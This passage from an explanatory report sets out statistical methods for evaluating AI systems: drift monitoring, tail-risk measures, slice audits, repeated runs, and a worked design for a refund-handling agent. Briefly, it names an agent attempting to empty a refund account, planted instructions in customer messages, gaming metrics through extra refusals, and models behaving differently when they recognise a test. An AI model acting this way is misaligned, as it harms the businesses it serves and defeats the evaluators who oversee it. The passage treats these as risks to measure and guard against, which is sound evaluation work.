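Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily scores, and the alarm goes off when C exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day keeps the total near zero as long as the scores stay at their normal level. A value of 0.5 is suited to catching a drop of about one standard deviation.

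Suppose a system normally scores 90% on a daily panel of 225 questions, so its daily score has a standard deviation of 2 points. On day 4 its true accuracy falls to 88%.

| Day | Score | Shortfall in standard deviations | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 87% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 89% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 86% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
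| 8 | 89% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 88% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 87% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 90% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 87% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 13 | 88% | 1.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the tenth day of the decline. A Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm, because its lower limit is 84% and no score fell below 86%. A 30-day average would have dropped by only 0.7 points.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares how many results each method needs, on average, before it gives an alarm.

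| Change in true level, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster for small changes and slightly slower for large ones, so the chapter notes that engineers often run both.

False alarms add up when an evaluator monitors many things. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a website that tracks 25 models with 75 detectors, three for each model, covering coding, reasoning and tool use. If each detector gave a false alarm once every 465 days, the site would get one about every six days. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper, warns that frequent false alerts lead to alarm fatigue.

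On 8 November 2026, none of the site's 75 detectors had fired. They use the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that compares each day's score with the running mean. The coding and reasoning detectors ignore the first 0.01 of each daily shortfall and fire when the rest adds up to 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, a sudden 5-point drop would take at least eight days to trigger an alarm, and a 1-point drop normally wouldn't trigger one. The lack of alarms is therefore evidence against large, lasting declines, but not against small ones. The site also offers a service that uses these detectors to route requests between models, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about drift.

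### LiveNerf and the limits of a small panel

Many users suspect that companies quietly weaken models after launch to save money. The pseudonymous developer NinjaHawk tested this for Claude Opus 5.5 in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026), using LiveNerf, an open-source project that began collecting data about two and a half days after launch.

NinjaHawk started with 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects and ran each one four times. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. NinjaHawk built the daily panel from 78 questions that the model got right only some of the time, plus 12 control questions.

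A small loss of ability lowers accuracy more on uncertain questions like these than on easy ones. In a standard logistic model, a loss that lowers the success rate on an uncertain question from 50% to 45% lowers it on an easy question from 99% to only 98.8%. Even allowing for its more random results, one uncertain question provides as much information about the loss as roughly 25 easy ones. Easy questions are better at detecting a fault that randomly corrupts 5% of answers, which would lower accuracy from 99% to 94% on easy questions and from 50% to 47.5% on uncertain ones. The panel is therefore better at detecting a loss of ability than an intermittent fault.

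| Days | Accuracy | Change from baseline, with standard error | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 58.4% | | 588 |
| 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 |
| 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 |

Neither change is as large as its standard error, so LiveNerf detected no decline over the 30 days. However, its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real change, was limited. NinjaHawk had decided in advance to require 99% confidence, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.6 points. A true drop of that size would pass the threshold only half the time, and NinjaHawk estimates that the smallest reliably detectable drop is about 6.6 points. Detecting a 2-point drop as reliably would take about 11 times as many answers.

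A 6.6-point drop confined to these 78 questions would lower accuracy on all 2,336 by only 0.2 points, so the panel can detect some losses that a broad benchmark would miss.

NinjaHawk also made the model worse on purpose to see whether the panel would notice.

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
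| Low effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | About −23% |

If these margins are also standard errors, none of the accuracy drops reaches the 99% threshold, not even the one from swapping in an older model. These trials had fewer samples than the daily windows, but output length still changed a lot. In the daily results, median length stayed within about 3% of the baseline, so a hidden cut from high to medium effort is unlikely, even though the accuracy scores alone can't rule it out.

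Choosing questions that a model sometimes gets wrong also tends to select bad questions. An audit of 80 questions found eight answer keys that looked incorrect and about 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged because replacing questions halfway through would have made the results no longer comparable with the baseline.

LiveNerf also uses a fixed version of Claude Code with fixed settings. This keeps product updates from affecting the scores, but it means the project couldn't have detected most problems like those of spring 2026. NinjaHawk claims only that there was no detectable change on this panel, and notes that it doesn't test coding agents or long conversations.

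### Detecting a change without measuring quality

Showing that a model has changed takes far fewer answers than showing that it has got worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens. It costs 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for MET, an earlier method that uses only the model's outputs. The researchers checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses through which customers' software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Two of the companies they contacted said they could not share details.

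Some companies don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes without them by using prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. Suppose the model's internal score for token A is 0.01 higher than for token B. At an ordinary temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the choice is), the model picks A 50.2% of the time. At 0.01, it picks A 73% of the time. If a small change to the model reverses the gap, the share of A at the low temperature falls to 27%, which takes only a few samples to notice.

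Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using e-values, a way of accumulating evidence that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. None of these methods shows whether a change made the model better or worse, so an alarm is a reason to run a quality test.

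### When complaints are false alarms

User complaints prompted the investigations into both Claude incidents. But with enough users, some will complain even when nothing has changed. Suppose a coding agent fails 10% of tasks at random, and a million people each give it 20 tasks a day. Each day, about 11,000 of them will see at least six failures, three times the average. Anthropic said in both reports that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

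Willison remarked in 2025 that complaints about declining quality are often unfounded. In April 2026, he concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that two months of complaints about Claude Code were based on real problems.

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. Complaints had increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although the company's main product metrics showed no problem. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time and added a way to trace each complaint to the hardware that had handled the request. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

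The team did find several smaller faults. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and more sessions were doing this over time. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some users had therefore noticed real faults, even if many others had just been unlucky.

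OpenAI's investigation may also have missed a performance problem. In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, attributed the problem to a security measure that ran whenever Codex started. By this account, the measure first shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, so it was already in the product while the team was looking for faults. It shipped too late to explain the complaints from September.

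## Which evaluation designs expose these failures, and what are their limits?

A daily set of test questions can detect that a model has gotten worse after release, but it will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests. Evaluators therefore need several measurements, since each has its own weakness.

| Hidden failure | Measurement that can reveal it | Data or access needed | Main weakness |
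|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe too rare for the test set | Importance sampling | A rough idea of where failures occur | Overlooked kinds of failure make the estimate too low |
| Severe failures counted like mild ones | Cost per failure, and CVaR at several cuts | A severity grade for every failure | Very few cases in the tail |
| Poor results for a small group | Accuracy by slice | Group labels and a few hundred cases per group | False alarms, and groups nobody labelled |
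| Success that doesn't repeat | pass^k | Several runs of each task | Little information about new tasks |
| Damage during a successful run | A second grader that checks the action log | Complete logs and rules for misconduct | Side effects the rules leave out |
| Proxy reward rising while quality falls | Independent scores during training | People or a better model to grade answers | The grader's own mistakes |
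| Lost plasticity | Training a copy on something new | Model weights | Results for one new task may not hold for another |
| Narrower outputs | pass@k at large k, and coverage of rare topics | Many outputs and a list of topics | Lucky guesses and unlisted topics |
| Drift after release | A fixed daily panel with a cumulative-sum test | Regular access to the live system | Changes the panel doesn't cover |

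A company that rents a commercial model can make most of these measurements itself, but it depends on the developer for plasticity tests and independent scores during training.

### An evaluation for a million transactions

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle a million refund requests over the next year. Before testing, the retailer defines three severity classes and sets a limit for each.

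| Class | Example | Cost of one failure | Highest acceptable rate | Expected yearly cost at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A clerk has to correct a reply | $10 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| Serious | A refund goes to the wrong person | $2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 |
| Catastrophic | The agent empties the refund account | $10 million | 1 in 100 million | $100,000 |

At the limit for catastrophic failures, the retailer has about a 1% chance of losing the account during the year. This limit has to be hard because, judged by expected cost alone, the $100,000 saved by preventing 50 serious errors would offset the expected cost of doubling the chance of a catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

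Random testing can't confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100 million because, by the rule of three, it would take 300 million runs without a failure. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running one coding agent on a 500-task benchmark at $225, or 45 cents a task. At that price, 300 million runs would cost $135 million.

The retailer therefore needs a safeguard that the agent can't override. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend letting the model propose actions while a separate system authorises them. Low-risk actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones need independent verification. Theirs is a perspective paper and doesn't measure how well this works, but the retailer can test the two parts separately:

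- The agent attempts a catastrophic action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests, which takes 300,000 clean runs to show, or fewer with importance sampling.
- The safeguard lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts, which takes 3,000 scripted attempts without a miss.

Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100 million, and testing them separately takes about 303,000 runs instead of 300 million. The multiplication assumes that the safeguard blocks the agent's real attempts as often as the scripted ones. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting software applies here, since a request that confuses the agent may also confuse the person checking it. If the safeguard missed one real attempt in ten, the retailer could expect one catastrophe a year. Reviewers may also become less careful. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that people's reliance on a system can grow faster than its record justifies, and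 that severe failures may be too rare to correct that overreliance. The retailer should therefore keep adding scripted bad requests to the reviewers' queue after release.

For the more common errors, the retailer can follow a procedure from Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, which tests an agent together with the people who review its work:

reliability = c · a + (1 − c) · h

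Here c is the share of cases the agent handles alone, a is its success rate on those, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. If the agent handles 90% of requests alone and gets 99.5% of them right, and reviewers correctly resolve 98% of the others, reliability is 99.35%.

The evaluator uses one set of cases to decide which requests go to reviewers, then freezes that rule and tests it on held-out cases. The agent qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. With a target of 99%, 7 failures in 1,000 held-out cases are too many, because the observed reliability is 99.3% but the 95% lower bound is 98.7%. With 20 failures in 3,000 cases, the observed reliability is about the same, but the lower bound is just above 99%, so the agent qualifies. If the agent fails the test, the retailer can change the rule but needs new held-out cases to test it again.

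Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about hospital records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.8% and 72.5% correctly on their own. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet needed 29.6%. The procedure chose cases for review using each agent's stated confidence, so the gap suggests that Sonnet's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. These results depend on an assumed success rate for the reviewers, and 76% is far below what a retailer would want for payments.

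The remaining parts of the design cover failures that an overall reliability figure can hide:

- **Slice reports.** The retailer lists 20 slices in advance, such as languages and refund types, and collects about 330 cases for each. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a slice that fails 10% of the time when the usual rate is 5%, after a strict correction for checking 20 slices. For a single slice, about 185 cases would be enough.
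- **Repeated runs.** The agent handles 500 of the requests four times each, on copies of the retailer's systems, and the retailer reports pass^4. These count as 500 independent cases, not 2,000.
- **Stress tests.** The retailer plants outdated records, slow databases, customer messages containing instructions to the agent, and payment errors that don't show whether the money went through. It reports these results separately, since such hazards are much rarer in use.
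- **Tracking after release.** Behavioural measures include accuracy on a fixed panel, duplicate payments and the share of requests sent to reviewers. If the retailer trains its own model, it also tests a copy's ability to learn before each update. Each measure has its own alarm, so better accuracy can't cancel out a loss of plasticity.

### Choosing tests on a limited budget

Few evaluators can run every test they want to. Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks without first running the agent, using published results from ten benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. They found that the best subset for estimating an agent's success rate was usually poor for finding its failures.

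The best method overall for estimating the success rate was to sort tasks into categories, such as by software project and length of description, and take one from each category in turn. With 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, its median error was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. It did worse than random selection on a set of competitive programming problems, with an error of 13.8 points compared with 4.2.

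The best way to find failures was to have a language model rate several aspects of each task's difficulty, then run the tasks it rated hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, this found a median of 53 failures in 100 tasks, nearly twice the 27 found by random selection. But an evaluator who used those tasks to estimate GPT-5.2 Codex's success rate would get 47%, compared with 72.8% on the full benchmark.

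Hard tasks also cost more to run. The 100 hardest cost about $80 and a random 100 about $45, so finding each failure cost roughly $1.50 with the hardest tasks and $1.65 with the random ones. Paying the language model to rate the tasks reduces this small saving further, until that expense is spread across evaluations of several agents. None of the methods accounts for severity, so a set of tasks that exposes many failures may still miss the worst ones.

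### Comparing whole distributions

CVaR requires the evaluator to choose a cut, such as the worst 1%. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing two systems at every level of outcome. System X has first-order dominance over system Y if, for every threshold z, X is no more likely than Y to score z or lower:

P(X ≤ z) ≤ P(Y ≤ z) for every z

If X dominates the alternative, anyone who prefers better outcomes has reason to choose X. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that dominance guarantees a mean at least as high, but that an option can have a higher mean without dominating.

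Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy than first-order dominance. X dominates Y in this sense if, for every percentage p, the average of X's worst p% of outcomes is at least as good as the average of Y's worst p%. This average is called CVaR, and at 100% it is the mean. Anyone averse to risk then has reason to choose X.

In the first section's example, System A failed in 2% of cases with a loss of 1, and System B failed in 1 case in 10,000 with a loss of 200. Neither has first-order dominance, because B is less likely to cause any loss but more likely to cause a loss of 200. A does have second-order dominance. Its average loss over the worst x% of cases is lower than B's when x is below 2, and equal to B's otherwise. This conclusion doesn't depend on choosing a particular x, but a small change in the losses can overturn it. If B's failure caused a loss of 199, B would have a slightly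 lower mean loss and neither system would dominate.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduced second-order dominance as a way to rank language models. Because the curves for two models often cross, the paper measures how far each pair is from dominance. A model's violation ratio is the share of the squared gap between the curves that falls where the other model is ahead, so 0 means full dominance and 1 means dominance by the other model. The paper ranks each model by its average violation ratio against all the others.

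The study compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of quality. One model, Flan-T5, ranked near last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model outscores its rivals. A win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a terrible one. The result is therefore a good argument against win rates, but a weaker one against mean scores, which reflect the size of a loss.

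The method also limits how much a disaster can count, because Nitsure and colleagues converted each quality measure to a percentile before combining them. The worst answer in the test gets a score near zero whether it is slightly worse than the next one or far worse. An evaluator who has costs in dollars should compare those directly.

Later studies have applied the idea to other comparisons. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared GPT-4o with people on two tests of recognising emotions. It rejected the hypothesis that people dominate GPT-4o, but not the hypothesis that GPT-4o dominates people (p = 0.89), and concluded that GPT-4o dominates people. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a test can also fail to reject dominance when it has too little data to detect a violation. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) plots the risk cost that agents exceed at each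 tail probability and finds lower curves for its own method with four language models. This is the same kind of comparison, restricted to the tail, although the paper's analysis doesn't call it dominance.

### Tail estimates from a handful of cases

System B's true CVaR for the worst 1% of cases is 2. In a test of 1,000 cases, the worst 1% is ten cases. In about 90% of such tests, all ten have zero loss, so the estimate is 0. If the test includes one failure, the estimate is 200/10, or 20.

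A wide cut doesn't solve the problem, because CVaR then reflects only the mean cost, as it did for System B at the 5% cut. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that take several steps. For System B, CVaR gives no information beyond the mean until the cut is narrower than 0.01%, and a test needs 100,000 cases to put even ten in that part of the tail.

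Bourigault and colleagues reduce the number of runs by testing some steps of a task more often than others. An evaluator who can recreate the situation at a given step can test that step without running the task from the start. A small pilot test estimates how much the uncertainty at each step affects CVaR, and the steps that matter most get the largest share of the remaining budget. On a task in which a language model reviewed answers to financial questions in up to six calls, the squared error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with complete runs on the same testing budget. However, a pilot can miss a rare, severe outcome and lead the evaluator to neglect the step where it occurs. A safer version bases half of its allocation on how often the agent reaches each step.

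### Three false positives about tail shape

Some researchers want to measure the shape of the tail as well as its average. The usual statistic is the tail index, ξ. A positive value means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative value means outcomes have an upper limit. The difference matters because a KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed errors in a reward model, as Kwa and colleagues showed.

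Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index reveals anything that simpler measures miss. Zhou looked for two language models whose average toxicity was practically equal, both overall and in the worst tenth of their answers, but whose tail indices differed by more than 0.10. The rules, fixed before the main runs, also required enough extreme results, a good fit to the standard tail formula, and an estimate that stays stable when the threshold for "extreme" changes.

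The number of extreme results needed from each model is roughly:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

With ξ near zero, detecting a difference Δ of 0.10 requires about 1,570 extreme results (n) per model. If the top 5% of results count as extreme, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many.

Zhou ran four open models on 30,000 prompts each and scored the answers with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. The rules caught three false positives:

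1. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 extreme results, yet it passed the test of fit.
2. The raw scores suggested very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1, and many toxic answers were bunched just below that limit. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no limit, the heavy tails disappeared.
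3. One pair of models seemed to differ by 0.139 when the top 3% of results counted as extreme. No pair passed at the other four thresholds, and one model's index varied too much between thresholds for the difference to mean anything.

None of the six pairs met all the requirements. A second scorer, based on how improbable each answer was under another language model, also led to a rejection. With this scorer, the tail formula fitted none of the models, so the study did not compare the shapes of their tails.

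This is good evidence that tail-shape estimates are easy to get wrong, but weak evidence that tail shape is uninformative. Only one pair of models was similar enough on the simpler measures to test the claim, and its indices differed by 0.095, just under the limit. Even with a true difference of 0.10, the procedure would have detected it less than half the time. Zhou also chose the top 1% as the final threshold after seeing the data. That leaves 300 of the 30,000 results, fewer than the 500 that the study's own rules require.

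### False alarms from slices

When *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced a tool that searches for weak slices automatically, it also compared several corrections for the false alarms that come from checking so many. One of them, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each of m slices, sorts them from smallest to largest, and compares the i-th with:

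(i / m) · q

Here q is the acceptable share of false alarms. The procedure flags every slice up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. Suppose 20 slices have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.014 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.1. If q is 10%, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so it flags three slices. An uncorrected 5% rule would flag four, and the stricter Bonferroni correction, which sets a limit of 0.10/20 = 0.005 for every slice, would flag only one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that, with enough data, a version of the procedure also works for overlapping groups when each outcome is a simple yes or no.

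Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how often such checks find false patterns. They randomly shuffled a model's errors among the test questions, so any pattern found was false. With 41 candidate properties and 115 questions, their own method selected at least one false pattern 23% of the time, and Benjamini–Hochberg did so 4.6% of the time. Requiring the pattern to reappear in a second set of questions lowered these rates to 8.5% and 1.4%.

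Protecting against false alarms also makes real problems harder to detect. In simulations of the same size where one property raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, Repantis and colleagues' method confirmed the effect only 3.8% of the time. The gap had to reach 46 or 47 points for the method to find it in 80% of simulations. A report of "no weak slices" from a test this small is therefore weak evidence that none exist. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that audits of medical models publish their statistical power and correction for multiple comparisons alongside the estimates.

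### What repeated runs cost

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between full runs, depending on the agent. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a true 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 full runs of each agent, or roughly $2,000 per agent at $225 a run. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36 runs, or roughly $8,000 per agent.

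Comparing agents on a single task can take even more repeats. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a model upgrade on its coding task takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling different agents apart takes 39 to 113.

Repeats are much less useful for predicting performance on new tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, so further repeats had little variation to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The best number of runs per problem depends on costs:

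R = √[(variance within problems / variance between problems) × (cost of a new problem / cost of a run)]

In this study the first ratio was about 0.28. If writing and checking a new problem costs 50 times as much as one run, the best number of runs per problem is about four. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem to measure the variation, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Their figures come from one benchmark with little randomness in the models' word choice, so other tasks may justify more runs.

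Agents given long tasks may be one such case. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished their task in some runs but not others.

### Gaming a published measure

Once a measure affects sales or approval, developers have a reason to improve the number instead of the system. They could lower CVaR by grading failures as less severe, pass a slice report by choosing which slices to list, or reduce a hallucination rate by training the model to decline more questions. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that the gap between a proxy and the real objective becomes more serious when a model can act on its environment.

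Scores can also rise without any intent to cheat. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an agent, all with a true accuracy of 95%, and tests each on 1,000 cases. If their chance errors are independent, the top score will average about 96.3%. Testing the chosen version, unchanged, on new cases removes this bias, unless the developer keeps repeating the process until a version passes. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in use.

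### When an average is the right guide

Averages stabilize with far less data than tail estimates. In Asgari and colleagues' study, even a random sample of 100 tasks gave a success rate within a few points of the full benchmark's. People can also compare averages without agreeing on a cutoff for the tail or a set of slices. The expected value is the right basis for a decision when losses add up, the metric reflects their true size, and the evaluator can estimate them well.

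Over a million transactions, Systems A and B should each cost about 20,000 units in total, with a standard deviation of 140 for A and about 2,000 for B. An operator that can absorb individual losses of 200 can budget from the mean for either system. A third system that fails on average once in a million transactions, at a cost of 20,000 per failure, has the same mean, but the mean is a poor guide to its cost for the year because it has a 37% chance of costing nothing and a 26% chance of costing at least 40,000.

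Each hidden failure breaks at least one of the three conditions:

| Hidden failure | Condition that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe too rare for the test set | Good estimate | Most tests contain no example |
| Severe failures counted like mild ones | True size | Every failure counts as 1 |
| A loss that bankrupts or injures | Costs add up | Later gains can't make up for it |
| Poor results for a small group | Costs add up | Gains for other users don't compensate the group |
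| Success that doesn't repeat | Costs add up | One failure can spoil a whole series of tasks |
| Damage during a successful run | True size | The score records only the success |
| Late disaster in reinforcement learning | True size | Discounting shrinks the loss |
| Proxy reward rising while quality falls | True size | The reward no longer tracks quality |
| Lost plasticity | True size | The cost falls on later training, which the score ignores |
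| Narrower outputs | True size | pass@1 gives no credit for a second solution |
| Drift after release | Good estimate | Old results describe an earlier system |

Evaluators can fix some of these problems and still use an average. Assigning each failure its correct cost makes the mean reflect severity, and using a shorter time window makes it a better estimate of current performance. The retailer can manage minor errors by their mean cost because they are frequent enough to measure, each costs about $10, and a year's total is the sum of the individual costs.
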